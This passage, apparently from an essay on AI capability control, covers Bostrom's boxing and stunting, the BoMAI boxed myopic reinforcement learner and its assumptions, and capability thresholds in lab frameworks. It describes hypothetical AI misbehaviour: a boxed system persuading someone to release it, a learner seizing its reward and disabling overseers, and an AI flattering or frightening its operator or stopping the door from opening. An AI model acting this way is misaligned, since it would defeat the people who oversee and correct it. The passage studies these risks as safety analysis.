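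However, building a general AI that reliably avoids a search is hard. Better understanding helps with almost any goal, so ordinary planning will keep finding reasons to gain more of it. For example, an AI that restocks gloves would do better if it could forecast flu and knew how the sales manager thinks. Yudkowsky notes that designers would need to counter this tendency throughout the system. He also rejects the popular suggestion of removing an AI's "drive" or "emotion" to curb its ambitions, because a system that picks the plan with the best expected result may have no such part to remove.

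Drexler replies that not every goal leads a system to seek knowledge or resources. A translation system would translate better if it knew more chemistry, but it doesn't plan ways to learn it. This seems right for systems that turn one input into one output, but it is less convincing for an agent that works on a task for hours and chooses its own steps, because the obvious next step is often to look something up.

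In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses limits on both power and understanding and calls them both "capability control". His use of "capability" is broader than the one in AI testing. "Boxing" confines the system physically or restricts its channels to the outside world. "Stunting" restricts its mind, for instance by running it on slow hardware or giving it little information.

Bostrom argues that a boxed system is useless if nobody can talk to it, but one that people can talk to might persuade someone to let it out. A stunted system might be too weak to be worth building, or still strong enough to be dangerous, and nobody knows what level of ability would be both useful and safe. Withholding information may achieve less than designers expect, because a superintelligence could infer a lot from small amounts of evidence, including the design of its own code. Bostrom concludes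 that such measures are at best temporary and secondary, and that people will eventually have to shape what the system wants.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the image of a giant mind in a box misleading, because they expect supervisors with AI tools to keep up with the systems they supervise. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom comes from this expectation. If the gap between a system and its supervisors stays small, people can foresee most of what it might do with its permissions and can judge what it tells them, but if the gap becomes very large, they can rely only on limits that don't depend on human judgement.

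### An AI with nothing to gain outside the room

Some designers have tried to remove an AI's reason to seek power without limiting its understanding. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes one such design, BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence".

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, which chooses its actions to earn as much numerical reward as possible. A capable enough reinforcement learner could become dangerous. When a person assigns the reward, the learner might earn more by seizing control of the reward than by doing its job. It would then have an incentive to disable anyone who might take that control back.

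Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this with the following arrangement.

1. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and awards a reward between 0 and 1.
2. Work is divided into episodes with a time limit. The AI chooses its actions to maximise the reward from the current episode alone.
3. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves. Any steps still left in the episode earn nothing.
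4. A new episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, which locks the door again.

The AI receives all the reward it is trying to maximize before anything it has written can affect the outside world. So even if it worked out exactly how to take over the world, taking over would not increase that reward.

This design differs from an ordinary action permission because it works by giving the AI no reason to choose policies that would cause harm outside the room. The AI might still be able to cause great harm there, because the operator eventually leaves and remembers what the AI communicated.

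To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose every action in an episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so it calls on the mentor less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better in practice.

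These results depend on strong assumptions.

- No information can leave the closed room. Cohen and colleagues specify a room that blocks every known way for information to travel, with no network connection and a formally verified operating system. A channel that physicists haven't discovered would be outside the guarantee.
- The true workings of the world, and of the mentor's behaviour, are among the hypotheses the AI considers at the start. Meeting this condition takes so many hypotheses that nobody could run the algorithm on a real computer.
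- The AI doesn't settle on a model of the world that wrongly ties its reward to events outside the room. The safety proof needs an additional assumption to exclude this, roughly that such a mistaken model takes more memory to run than an accurate one.
- The AI has had enough experience. The word "asymptotically" in the title means that the guarantees hold in the long run, so they say little about early episodes.

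Even inside the room, the AI could gain by flattering or frightening the operator, who decides its reward. It also has a reason to stop the operator from opening the door early, because it would then earn nothing for the remaining steps.

The design also restricts which jobs the AI can do well. The operator has to give the reward before leaving, so can't wait to see how an idea turns out. That is fine for a mathematical proof that a program can check within minutes. But if the hospital asked for a forecast of August's glove use, the operator would have to judge it in July by how convincing it sounded. The purchasing agent couldn't work under these conditions at all, because the replies to its emails come from outside the room.

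### What laboratories do

Leading AI companies limit access, but they also take capability into account. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never releases it.

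The rule for development makes sense because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. Engineers may give it tools during training and testing, and a thief could copy its weights. The rule also differs from a fixed set of permissions, because greater capability alone is enough to require stronger controls.

OpenAI applied these thresholds to GPT-6 Astra, the model that did well on the puzzle games. In August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On September 1st it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. It planned to give the full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. So OpenAI left the model's understanding largely in place and tightened control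 over who could use it and how.

A threshold can trigger stronger controls only if the tests detect that a model has crossed it. A test with a small token budget could miss this, as AISI's results on hacking tasks suggest. Someone could also push a model over a threshold after testing, by giving it better memory or a better harness. The hospital could likewise require a new review of the purchasing agent's permissions whenever the agent does much better on a negotiation test, but it would have to repeat the test after every change to the agent's memory, token budget or model.
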